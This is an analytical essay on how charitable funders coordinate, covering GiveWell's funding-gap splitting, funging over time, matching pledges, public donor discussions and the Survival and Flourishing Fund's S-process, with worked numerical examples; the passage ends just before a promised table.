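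The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma doesn't quite fit Alice and Bob. In that game, refusing is the better choice whatever the other player does. But if Bob refuses to fund the favourite, Alice still does better by filling the gap, which gives her 1,200 units instead of 800. By retaliating, she would do 400 fewer units of good by her own estimate, so Bob may not believe she would do it. This weakens Hoffman's proposal, because a large funder that found others holding back would also do less good by its own estimate if it stopped paying. It also strengthens his objection to splitting, because a funder that splits accepts that kind of loss before anyone has held back.

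Hoffman's other objection was that half was too small a share for Good Ventures. It planned to give away about $10 billion, or $500 million a year over 20 years, and was giving the top charities about $50 million, a tenth of that annual sum. By the same standard, someone who earned $80,000 and gave away 10% of it would owe the top charities no more than $800 a year. He also compared the $500 million with the roughly $40 million that other donors gave to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2015, which put Good Ventures' fair share at 93%. Even after allowing for an unusually good year, he thought it was well above 80%.

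This calculation compares Good Ventures' whole annual budget with only what other donors gave to these charities. Hoffman called the estimate very rough and suggested surveying donors about their total giving. If the $40 million was a quarter of what those donors gave to all causes, their total was $160 million, and Good Ventures' share falls to about 76%. That is still much more than half, so his conclusion holds unless these charities received a much smaller fraction of the donors' giving than a quarter.

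GiveWell gave up the 50% rule a year later, for a different reason. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, guessed that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give might do more good than a dollar given to the top charities now. To illustrate, he imagined four independent ways this could happen, such as a large need for work on AI risk, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as valuable. The chance that at least one occurs is 34%, which is enough for the last dollar to do more good on average.

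If that guess is right, the top charities were never really Good Ventures' first choice, and Good Ventures had no obligation to fill their gaps. Karnofsky still recommended $50 million, partly to avoid a sudden change and partly because he did not want to put almost everything into unconventional causes. He kept splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems. But he had set aside time for the decision and regretted spending nearly all of it on coordination, since the value of the last dollar mattered more.

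### Gaps that carry over to the next year

Carl Shulman (2016), in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, found a flaw in splitting that applies whatever share the large funder pays. GiveWell had assured donors that under splitting, each dollar they gave would add about a dollar to the charity's funding. This is true within a single year, but if the unfilled part of the gap carries over, the large funder pays a share of it the next year. A donor who fills some of the gap this year therefore reduces the large funder's grant next year.

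Suppose an individual gives $1,000 to a charity whose unmet needs carry over from year to year, and another funder pays half of the charity's funding gap each year. The next year's gap is $1,000 smaller than it would have been, so the funder gives $500 less. It gives $250 less the year after, and $125 less the year after that. After three years it has cancelled 87.5% of the gift, and eventually it cancels nearly the whole gift. In Shulman's extreme case, a funder starts with a $1 billion gap and pays half of what remains every day in December. By the end of the month it has filled all but 47 cents, and anyone else who gave at the beginning has added almost nothing.

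Few needs wait indefinitely. A distribution of bed nets may go ahead a year late, but a researcher who takes another job is lost to the institute. If a fraction *d* of unmet needs disappears each year and the large funder pays a share *s* of what remains, the part of a small gift that is never offset is

*d* / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)).

Shulman gives results for a funder that pays half. The same formula applies to one that pays 80%, the minimum Hoffman thought fair for Good Ventures.

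| Unmet needs that disappear each year | Lasting effect of $100 if the funder pays half | Lasting effect of $100 if the funder pays 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $18 | $12 |
| 25% | $40 | $29 |
| 50% | $67 | $56 |
| All | $100 | $100 |

Hoffman's remedy makes Shulman's problem worse, because a funder that pays a larger share also offsets small gifts faster. This would not have troubled Hoffman, who accepted Shulman's point and thought such offsetting was mostly harmless. It matters more to donors who gave because GiveWell had told them their gifts would add to the charity's total. Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, thought GiveWell should address those earlier assurances even if it later changed the rule.

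He suggested that a large funder could limit itself to funding half of the new needs that arise each year, or estimate how much it was offsetting small gifts and compensate by matching donations. Either approach would give the funder less control over how much each charity received.

A commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that an early gift might lead the large funder to give more rather than less. If a very young organisation gets more money in its first year, it may grow and have a larger gap for the funder to fill in its second. Shulman agreed that this could happen. The effect probably matters more for a new AI safety group than for an established programme that distributes nets.

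Existential-risk institutes spend most of their money on people, so many of their funding needs are chances to hire that soon pass. In 2012, for example, FHI lost an applicant it wanted to another project while it was short of money. A gift that paid for that applicant in time would have achieved something no later grant could. A gift towards rebuilding FHI's reserves, however, would have left less for a large funder to rebuild a year later. By this reasoning, funging should be weakest in a real funding crunch, which further supports the gap-and-crunch rule, but only its crunch half.

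### How large funders respond now

Open Philanthropy used splitting only for GiveWell's top charities. In other fields it generally filled the gaps it thought important, though it often avoided supplying too much of one organisation's budget. A small gift from someone else can therefore shrink or increase the foundation's grant, depending on which policy applies. If the foundation intends to fill an institute's gap, another $1,000 from outside may save it $1,000. But if it would give more except that it refuses to provide over half of the budget, another $1,000 from outside lets it add $1,000 of its own. If its limit is 80%, it can add $4,000. A donor considering one of its grantees should ask whether such a limit is holding the grant down.

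The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants ask for part of their grant as a promise to match outside donations, according to its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. Applicants choose the rate, such as 25 cents, $1 or $4 for each dollar they raise, and the fund's grant formula favours applicants that accept a matching pledge. The fund's aims include a more predictable relationship with other donors, and it is willing to defer to them to some extent about how much an organisation should get.

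The fund matches gifts whether or not the pledge prompted them, including gifts that donors had already planned and gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge. Once donors have claimed the whole pledge, further gifts are not matched. MIRI's 2025 appeal raised more from donors than from matching, so the last gifts were probably not matched.

Sceptics also doubt that matching money ever depends on whether others donate. *A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* notes that the matching funder would usually have given anyway, and proposes that the funder lock its money in a computer-controlled contract that permanently destroys it if nobody matches it in time. This would convince other donors, but only because the funder would be prepared to waste money that could have helped another organisation.

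Coefficient Giving now uses a different rule for GiveWell's charities. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment from $175 million mainly because it expected more philanthropic money in future. It chose the amount largely to bring its funding bar and GiveWell's closer together. It was lowering its bar for global health to the equivalent of about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, and GiveWell had already lowered its own from 8 times to 6. If GiveWell's bar stays higher, Coefficient Giving will consider moving more money to GiveWell.

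This policy involves funging across a whole portfolio. If another donor gives GiveWell a very large sum, GiveWell can lower its bar, which gives Coefficient Giving less reason to fund GiveWell's recommendations and more reason to spend elsewhere. By Coefficient Giving's estimates, nothing is lost, because when the bars are equal the next dollar does as much good in either place. But a donor who thinks less of Coefficient Giving's other work, which includes advocacy and scientific research, loses something, just as Alice does when her gift frees Bob's money for a project she values at 2.

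In AI safety, the dilemma can also arise between large funders. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* lists several besides Coefficient Giving, including Longview Philanthropy and Astralis. Each might hope another will pay for an institute they both like. But there are few enough of them to talk directly, and Karnofsky thought large donors who did so could often agree on a fair split.

### Publishing a gap

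The 2014 LessWrong commenter wanted donors and organisations to discuss their finances regularly so that donors could see where money was short. These discussions could keep Alice and Bob from both filling the same gap, which would leave them with 1,000 units each, or both ignoring it, which would leave them with 800. But each would also learn that the other was willing to pay, which would give them both a reason to wait.

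Donors might not need to wait. If Alice announces during the discussion that she has already given her $100,000 to her second choice, Bob's best response is to fill the gap himself. She then scores 1,600 and he scores 1,200. Open discussion therefore favours donors who commit their money elsewhere early, as well as those who hold out longest.

GiveWell's practice of announcing only that a charity is about to reach its maximum is a compromise that prevents the worst duplication while revealing little about any donor's plans. One reader suggested publishing a running total instead, because seeing how much is still missing can motivate people to give. That may help fundraising, but it would also give every donor the information needed to offset the others' gifts. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (July 2026), GiveWell promised to tell donors if it reached a level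 of funding at which it thought there were more effective options. This resembles the old notice but applies to all of GiveWell's grants instead of one charity.

Secret pledges are harder to handle. Maxwell Fritz, commenting on the SCI case, asked what GiveWell would do if a donor filled a charity's whole funding gap and insisted on keeping the gift secret. He thought GiveWell should disclose it anyway, since otherwise it would be recommending a charity that had no room for more money. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, replied that GiveWell should keep any promise it had made, and should therefore promise secrecy very rarely.

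An existential-risk institute that publishes its own gap has the same difficulty. The hypothetical institute described earlier has a gap of $500,000. Suppose a donor privately tells the director that they plan to give another $100,000. If the director publishes a gap of $400,000 and other donors fill it, the institute ends up with the same amount it would have had without the donor, who may regret mentioning the plan. If the director keeps the figure at $500,000, the others may give $100,000 that the institute doesn't need. Under the SCI compromise, the director would publish a gap of $450,000, but would have to explain the rule so that readers didn't mistake that figure for the real gap.

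Some information prevents duplication at less risk. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that large funders crowd out other people's attention more than their money. He knew of several cases in which people had hesitated to investigate an opportunity because they did not want to interfere with Open Philanthropy's work. He wanted the foundation to list the investigations it was planning, carrying out or had abandoned, and the areas it had rejected because they were not limited by funding. Other donors could then see which areas nobody was examining, though a list of investigations near completion might still lead some of them to wait for the results.

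An organisation can likewise publish its reserves, its committed grants and what it would do with more money without revealing what anyone intends to give. Its estimate of expected donations is more sensitive. Donors need the estimate to calculate the funding gap, but it also shows them how much they can leave for others to give.

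## Public discussions between donors and organisations since 2012

LessWrong readers had already tried something like the 2014 proposal twice, and people have tried it in several other forms since. A regular public discussion would help donors choose between organisations only if it met most of five tests:

- Organisations give comparable figures. One institute's runway says little beside another institute's wish list.
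- The figures have a common date. A charity's bank balance in November, before the winter's gifts arrive, looks worse than its balance in January.
- The discussion happens regularly, because the end of a single grant can change an institute's needs.
- Donors disclose their plans. Otherwise organisations have to guess their expected income, and therefore their funding gaps.
- There is evidence that gifts moved, meaning that donors gave more, or gave to a different organisation, because of what they read.

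The 2014 commenter asked only for a discussion with representatives of the organisations once or twice a year. The other tests are stricter, but the commenter's heuristic depends on them, because nobody can tell which of two institutes has more room for funding without current, comparable figures.

### Three LessWrong threads

In the 2012 thread about FHI, a reader who had sent a long list of questions to another group seeking donations suggested doing something similar with FHI. To the reader's surprise, an FHI researcher answered the list written for the other group.

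The researcher warned that he knew little about the finances. When asked how much money FHI expected, he replied "No idea". He thought the university probably had a policy on how far to trust pledges. Several questions, such as one about career counselling and speaker events, did not apply to a research institute. He was more helpful about hiring and said that FHI had no interesting secrets, but donors still could not work out its funding gap. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute, was even busier than the researcher.

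The December 2013 discussion attracted more people who knew the finances. Staff or trustees of FHI, CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours explained what their organisations did or needed, each in different terms, and MIRI's director also took part. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the sources of FHI's income and ranked its uses for new money. CFAR explained which of its activities depended on donations. William MacAskill, a founder and trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought that $1 given to the Centre might plausibly do significantly more than $1 worth of good for existential-risk work, because some of the people it recruited would later fund or join FHI and MIRI. He also recommended CSER, where he thought that roughly $70,000 for management and grant applications would buy a significant chance of $1 million to $10 million in grants.

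Donors could learn from each of these answers but could not use them to rank the organisations. The representatives also disagreed about which organisation deserved credit for advising governments. When one commenter favoured FHI because its staff did this, the director of 80,000 Hours replied that Toby Ord, one of the advisers, had done most of this work through Giving What We Can, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Nick Bostrom had done the bulk of the consultations. He added, half-jokingly, that he would credit FHI for some consultations he had done himself while mostly representing CSER.

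One participant made a simpler request, that FHI announce each year roughly how much money it could receive before it went from a "great" giving opportunity to an "ok" one, and give updates on how close donors were to that sum. GiveWell set similar maximums for its top charities. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed to try, but preferred to have someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism question him first, because that person would be less biased and know more about the alternatives.

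His April 2014 interview came fairly close to this. He discussed three possible levels of extra money but did not say at what point a donor should give elsewhere. It is unclear whether FHI ever made such announcements annually.

Late in the 2013 thread, a commenter asked for an update, noting that people from nearly all the relevant organisations had replied but that this had "done little to resolve my confusion". The commenter still could not tell which organisation most needed funds or would do the most with them, and thought it unfortunate that groups with the same aims had to make what looked like competing appeals to the same donors.

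The proposal for a regular discussion followed in September 2014 and received two substantive replies. One commenter thought the idea was worth considering in future but expected MIRI or FHI to announce any funding shortage or target itself. In the meantime, the commenter advised donors to use MIRI's matching offers. Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the proposal, pointed to the previous year's thread, and offered to report on CSER's finances and room for more funding at the end of the year. The proposer then mentioned a plan for an interactive map of effective altruist projects and their funding. The plan had come up in a discussion involving .impact, a volunteer group that built software for effective altruists. The proposer thought the map would solve most of the problem and promised to report any progress.

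Organisations later announced their own funding crunches, CFAR within four months and Lightcone since then. But each organisation chose when to make its appeal, and CFAR's did not tell donors whether FHI was worse off at the time. It is unclear whether Ó hÉigeartaigh published the report on CSER or whether anyone finished the map.

### Giving seasons on the EA Forum

A yearly public discussion began in 2023 on the EA Forum, a site run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. *EA Forum plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023) announced weekly themes and a "donation election", in which users would vote on how to divide a shared fund. One reader set up a prediction market on the result.

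By 2025 the season had a fixed order. According to *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025), it opened on 10 November with a week on funding strategy. In Marginal Funding Week, from 17 to 23 November, organisations described what extra donations would pay for. Voting in the election then ran until 7 December. Organisations could stand only if they had posted during Marginal Funding Week, according to *Marginal Funding Week 2025* (2025). This rule gave them a reason to take part and made them publish within the same seven days, so the season met the tests of a common date and regular repetition.

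According to EA Forum's *Donation Election 2025* (2025), anyone whose account was older than the announcement could vote. Voters ranked the candidates, and the top three shared the fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism matched the first $5,000, and anyone who gave $50 received a deliberately bad drawing of an animal. In a footnote to *Donation Election Fund*, the organisers warned that donors would probably use up the match quickly, so a $20 gift was unlikely to add $40 to the total.

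The donation elections distributed small sums. In 2023, 341 people voted on how to divide $34,856. The number of voters rose to 485 in 2024, according to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), and fell to 314 in 2025. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) reports payments totalling about $15,213 and thanks 44 donors. If that total includes the matching money, the donors gave about $230 each on average.

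None of the winners in these three years worked mainly on existential risk. The 2025 winners were the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation. The posts about extra funding have therefore mattered more than the prize for existential-risk organisations.

Those posts do not meet the test of comparable figures. In EA Forum's *Marginal Funding*, the organisers asked each project to describe how it would probably use extra donations and to add anything else that would help readers judge their value. They did not list reserves or expected income among the things to include. Tremlett and Valerie (2025), in *Meet the Candidates*, condensed the replies into a table, with help from the AI model GPT-5, and promised to add $10 to the fund for every person who spotted an error. Some of the needs that organisations reported that season were:

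| Organisation | What it said it needed |
|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $11.6 million for 2026, towards a plan to give out at least $20 million |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | No current funding gap, but new projects could absorb $5 million to $10 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $462 million for programmes already approved or likely to be approved over the next couple of years |
| ALI, an animal welfare group | $291,000 still missing from its 2025 budget of $1.25 million |

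One of these figures covers a year that was nearly over, another covers the following year, and a third covers about two years. The Shrimp Welfare Project had no funding gap but a good deal of room for more funding. It received $4,259.66, the same amount as the Against Malaria Foundation, which had a gap of $462 million. Voters would not have chosen this result if they wanted to fill the largest gap, but they might have if they cared about what the next dollar would achieve and thought the new shrimp projects were exceptionally good.

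The voting method makes the results a somewhat less accurate measure of voters' preferences. In each round, organisers counted only first choices and eliminated the candidate with the fewest. A commenter on *2024 Donation Election Results* criticised this for ignoring much of voters' ballots. By the commenter's count, the same three organisations would have won that year, but in a different order and with different shares.

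There is some evidence that the season affected donations. The organisers estimated that organisations that posted on the forum during the 2024 season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result. For comparison, MIRI alone raised $1.8 million from donors in its 2025 appeal. The organisers' estimate is not independent, and it does not show whether donors gave more than they had planned or diverted money from another charity that also needed it.

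Donors disclosed little before they gave. In *Where did you donate this year*, forum users listed the charities they had supported, and one ranked them by the size of the gift. Other donors can learn from such lists what people they trust think of an organisation, but only after those people have given.

The forum held another Funding Strategy Week in late November 2026, though it is unclear whether a vote followed. For that week, Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, which contains questions he had written for an AI safety strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people. He asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depended heavily on AI, as the OpenAI Foundation's money and the wealth of AI company employees do. If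 so, a crash could reduce the expected income of many organisations at once, even those that do not share a funder. A donor reading separate appeals could easily miss this shared risk. One of the commenters thought that a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding would also be worth much less in that case.

### Lists and databases

Some individuals have tried to compare organisations themselves, as Larks did until 2021. The blogger Zvi (2025) described organisations he thought were doing good work in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He had come across many of them as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers could sort a web version of the list by mission, by his confidence in the organisation, or by the funding needed. He warned that he had been very short of time and had relied on rules of thumb, and that some information might be out of date. The only earlier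 edition appeared in 2024. Zvi (2026) explained in *Giving Tuesday* that there was no 2026 edition because he had not had time to update the list. He began that post with a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, which he had founded.

Databases can spread this work among many people. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, so a donor can look up who has already received money. The database resembles part of the map planned in 2014, but past grants do not show what an organisation needs now.

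Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, announced a public database of people and organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI. He complained that nobody outside a project could tell whether it was fully funded or desperately needed $30,000 to survive another quarter. His team planned to create profiles from public sources. The organisations would then take over their profiles and add their runway, fundraising goals and the status of their applications to other funders. Experienced reviewers would publish their favourites with reasons, and anyone could comment.

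To start the database, its backer, Anton Makiievskyi, funded a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) gives 13 July as the deadline for priority review and 28 July as the date for final decisions. Recipients had to publish quarterly updates and report any other funding they received during the round. To reward people for investigating projects, the team set aside $100,000 of the money for the best commenters to give away. The team originally promised to make all applications public, but at launch it let applicants keep certain sensitive details private.

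If organisations keep their profiles current, the database will give donors figures that are closer to comparable than those in any of the forum threads. Its weak point is that the figures may not share a common date, since a runway entered in July will be wrong by November unless someone updates it. The team hopes that AI assistants will eventually update profiles and flag organisations that are running low on money. It also hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well.

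| Public discussion | Comparable figures | Common date | Regular repetition | Donors' plans disclosed | Evidence that gifts moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 thread | No; one shared list of questions | No | No | No | None |
| 2013 thread | No | Roughly, around Christmas | No | By a few individuals | None clearly due to the thread |
| 2014 thread | No | No | No | No | One gift of $30 |
| EA Forum giving seasons | No | Yes, within one week | Yearly since 2023 | Mostly after giving | Organisers' estimate of $130,000 to $150,000 for 2024 |
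| grantmaking.ai | Partly, through shared types of information | No | Continuous, if organisations update | Partly, through applications to other funders | A $1 million round, paid for by one donor |

The $30 came from a reader who thanked FHI for explaining that it needed money. The $1 million is evidence that the database can attract grant money, but Makiievskyi had committed it before the applications came in. A better test would be whether other donors fund projects they find there.

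### What public discussion does well

A post about an organisation's finances takes its staff a few hours to write and can reach thousands of people, including those who give too little to take part in a closed funding round. Anyone can ask questions, and everyone can read the answers. Such posts work particularly well when donors are wrong about which organisations are already funded.

In the 2013 discussion, one participant argued that CFAR sold a service and that the market should decide whether it was worth the price. Someone from CFAR replied that the workshops already paid for themselves and partly subsidised the organisation's other work. CFAR needed donations for its summer programme for gifted students, for scholarships and for much of its research. The participant might still have judged those activities a poor use of money, but the original argument did not address them.

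A similar exchange took place when Forethought asked for money in 2025. A reader asked why Coefficient Giving recommended Forethought to other donors but had not filled its funding gap with money from Good Ventures. The director answered that Coefficient Giving was still enthusiastic, but had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit Good Ventures' specific preferences. He could not comment on the foundation's reasons. This satisfied the reader, who trusted Coefficient Giving's judgement more than Good Ventures'. For a donor following the fill-what-is-left rule, that answer is more useful than the size of the gap, because it helps to show whether specialists had examined and rejected the organisation.

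Donors can also use a public discussion to say what would change their minds, which organisations can't learn from donations alone. After the 2025 vote, one forum user explained that they gave to Animal Charity Evaluators, which publishes comprehensive reviews, rather than to the winning Animal Welfare Fund, to encourage the fund to publish more about its grants.

### What it does badly

The people who know an organisation's finances usually work there. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial, and that it is often very hard to tell how much room for funding an organisation has. In the EA Forum's *Donation Election Discussion Thread*, an employee of Animal Charity Evaluators ranked that organisation first and acknowledged that this was partly because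 they worked there. They also gave it a significant part of their salary, so the vote was probably sincere, but it adds little to what other donors could have guessed.

Some appeals have been candid despite the organisations' self-interest. The Shrimp Welfare Project admitted that it had no current funding gap, and MacAskill recommended CSER over MIRI and FHI while also making the case for his own organisation. One forum user thanked the organisations that posted in 2025 for not being too "donor-grabby". People who expect to appeal to the same readers next year have some reason to be honest. But a claim that $1 will produce more than $1 of value elsewhere is much harder for readers to check than a statement about a bank balance or a pending grant. Organisations therefore have the most freedom to exaggerate such claims, which are also the ones donors most need help judging.

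Public discussions also take staff time. When Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote his long reply in 2013, he had recently been doing the work of several people, and one reader suspected that FHI might not have time to provide such detail regularly. Small organisations lose the most, since the person who writes the appeal often also does the research. If 50 organisations had equally shared $150,000, the top estimate from the 2024 season, each would have raised $3,000. That would easily pay for a day of writing, but not for two weeks of preparing accounts and answering comments.

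Donors have kept their plans mostly private in all of these discussions, because a donor who reveals a planned gift may cause others to withhold theirs. In 2013 a commenter asked whether a donor could give money to CSER and get it back if CSER won more than $500,000 in grants. Nobody in the thread answered, although an answer could have helped other donors.

A volunteer with a full-time job commented on the grantmaking.ai round that they could do little with $5,000, but would leave their job to work on AI safety if enough donors pledged to cover the whole cost. They suggested pledges that took effect only once the total passed a threshold, so that six donors with $5,000 each could promise $30,000 without any of them risking a gift too small to matter. The team replied that applicants should state the minimum they needed and that one funder would probably cover the full amount for a good application.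 It had no explicit mechanism for joint pledges and thought that good applicants were scarcer than money. If that is right, small AI safety projects may benefit more from being found by funders than from learning what each donor plans.

Openness can also make reviewers less independent. Another commenter worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favour familiar names. The commenter suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately, then recording how those opinions changed after discussion. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for the first round. As a result, when several reviewers praise a project, donors cannot easily tell whether they reached that view separately.

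### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

There is some direct evidence that these public discussions have sometimes failed. The person who asked for an update in the 2013 thread had read the organisations' explanations and still could not choose. This is only one reader's experience, but the thread was meant for comparing the organisations, and the lack of common figures explains the difficulty. The forum's posts also use different periods and different meanings of need. Zvi's list lapsed in 2026 for lack of time.

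There is much less evidence about whether donors changed where they gave, but that does not mean they didn't. Nobody systematically asked readers of the early threads where they gave. A reader could have sent CFAR $5,000 after the 2013 discussion without mentioning it, and the person who started that thread did not say in it where his mother's money went. It is also unclear what happened to the CSER report and the funding map. Neither can be counted as a success, but the uncertainty does not show that Ó hÉigeartaigh or the volunteers broke a promise.

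No one tried exactly what the 2014 commenter proposed, which was for MIRI, FHI and similar institutes to report together once or twice a year. The EA Forum's discussions follow a regular schedule, but they cover many causes and the organisers do not require standard accounts. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a smaller discussion with standard accounts would have worked.

In 2025 the forum's organisers asked people to tell them if the page of appeals led to any donations, but people who give quietly may not answer, and a charity may never know that it lost a gift. The organisers could easily collect better evidence by asking readers in early November where they intended to give and how much, then asking the same people in January what they had done. The answers would show whether donors had moved towards the organisations that reported the greatest need, though they would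 not prove that the posts caused every change.

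## Closed funding rounds in which evaluators compare organisations

In a closed round, a donor sets money aside and then asks a small group of evaluators to compare the applicants by a fixed procedure. Readers of the public discussions could also compare organisations, but they didn't have to give anything afterwards. One calculation divides all the money in a closed round, so evaluators can't hold back their own share until they see who else fills a gap. They can also discuss plans and budgets that an organisation might not want to publish.

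The best-documented example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million, originally from Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, and the donors decide whether to make the grants.

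### How a round works

A round takes six to eight months. The steps below come mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and Zvi's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). Zvi was an evaluator in 2021 and 2024, and a few details are from the 2021 round.

1. Organisations fill in a common form. It also requests a *speculation grant*, which one of a group of trusted individuals can approve before the round begins. In 2024 a speculation grant of at least $10,000 guaranteed a place in the round.
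2. The funder chooses the evaluators, called *recommenders*. In 2021 Tallinn wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, and he left part of the selection to chance.
3. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on them. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but cannot fund it.
4. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do there.
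5. The recommenders hold three or four meetings of about three hours. The software highlights their disagreements, and they revise their curves until a deadline.
6. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the next dollar is worth in each one's hands.
7. The program simulates the grants. The funder can adjust the result, and can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

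The program assigns $1,000 at a time. As Zvi describes it, the recommenders take turns, and each one's next $1,000 goes to whichever applicant that recommender now values most. That value depends on how much the applicant has already received, including from the other recommenders. This continues until every recommender's share runs out.

Another participant, who was less sure of the details, remembered that the funder's curves determined which recommender went next. If the funder trusts all the recommenders equally, both versions amount to taking turns. Otherwise, the order can affect who pays for an applicant that several recommenders like.

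Only the proportions between a recommender's own ratings matter in this calculation. A recommender who doubles all their ratings directs the same grants, so nobody gains by exaggerating everything. But the program also can't account for one person's 10 meaning more than another's.

### An example with $300,000

Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, can each direct $150,000. The applicants are a biosecurity laboratory, a policy group and a training course. The table gives the value each recommender puts on an applicant's first $1,000. The value of each additional $1,000 then falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000.

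| Recommender | Laboratory | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Omar, before the discussion | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Omar, after the discussion | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Before the discussion, Ruth gives her first $100,000 to the laboratory. The laboratory's next $1,000 is then worth 5 to her, the same as the policy group's first $1,000, so she divides her remaining $50,000 between the two. Omar gives all his money to the course because, even after it has $150,000, its next $1,000 is worth 2.5 to him, compared with about 2.1 at the laboratory.

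Ruth then persuades Omar that he has underrated the laboratory, and he doubles his rating. The last row of the next table shows what would have happened if the program had averaged their original curves instead of letting them take turns.

| Method | Laboratory | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, before the discussion | $117,000 | $33,000 | $150,000 |
| Taking turns, after the discussion | $125,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
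| Averaging the original curves | $145,000 | $36,000 | $118,000 |

The laboratory gains only about $8,000 from the discussion, although it was the only applicant they discussed. Omar now gives it $25,000, so Ruth gives it less and moves the difference to the policy group, which gains $17,000. Funging therefore occurs inside the S-process too.

The giver's dilemma also remains in closed rounds. By Omar's new estimates, the grants made after the discussion do 1,719 units of good. If he had not shared his change of mind, the original grants would have done 1,764, because Ruth would have paid for more of the laboratory and left him more money for the course. The participant who remembered the funder's curves thought recommenders had less reason to be dishonest than in other systems, but they clearly still have some. In 2021, Zvi saw many opportunities to act strategically. He tried not to use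 them and believed that the others didn't use them either.

Ruth thinks the course is worthless, but it gets half the money before the discussion and well over a third afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and warns that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2024, for example, it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant.

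This can protect unusual work from a cautious majority. It can also fund something that most of the group thinks harmful, because the calculation counts expected harm as zero benefit. In 2021 Zvi suggested letting recommenders enter negative values and funding widely shared favourites first. Since 2024 the program has included a "synthetic mean recommender", which allocates part of the money using the average of everyone's curves. That helps applicants with broad support, but it cannot stop a determined recommender from funding a project that the others oppose.

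### The rounds since 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the totals up to 2024, including speculation grants where the fund counted them.

| Year | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One round, late in the year |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
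| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | The general round and $4.1 million for a proposed type of AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round, including matching pledges |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund exceeded its published estimate in every general round from the second half of 2022 to 2025. An organisation that used these estimates to predict its income, and so its funding gap, would usually have underestimated the total available. For 2026 the fund planned a main round of $14 million to $28 million, and separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

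It would have had more trouble predicting its own share. The fund's standard design has six recommenders, but twelve took part in 2024 and again in 2025. Six worked on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track recommenders paid special attention to preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track recommenders paid special attention to using AI to help people with little power. All three tracks could fund any eligible applicant.

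| Recommendations by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |

In 2025 the three recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track directed about $4.7 million each, almost twice the Main Track average. The fund had expected them to direct $2 million to $4 million in total. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinction meant less than before.

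The fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025, mostly as a matching pledge. The Freedom Track supplied all of the first grant and 97% of the second. Zvi, who was on that track both times, thought in 2024 that MIRI deserved support, but that its needs were so large and it was so well known that his limited money would do more good elsewhere. A small grant from this fund is therefore weak evidence that the recommenders had a low opinion of an organisation.

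Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was a Main Track recommender in 2025. More than a decade earlier, he had explained FHI's finances to LessWrong readers.

### Who would have received the next $5 million

After the 2024 round, the fund reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million, and published the results for other donors. It listed only increases of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the organisation's basic request. The table shows some of the results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), alongside the original recommendations.

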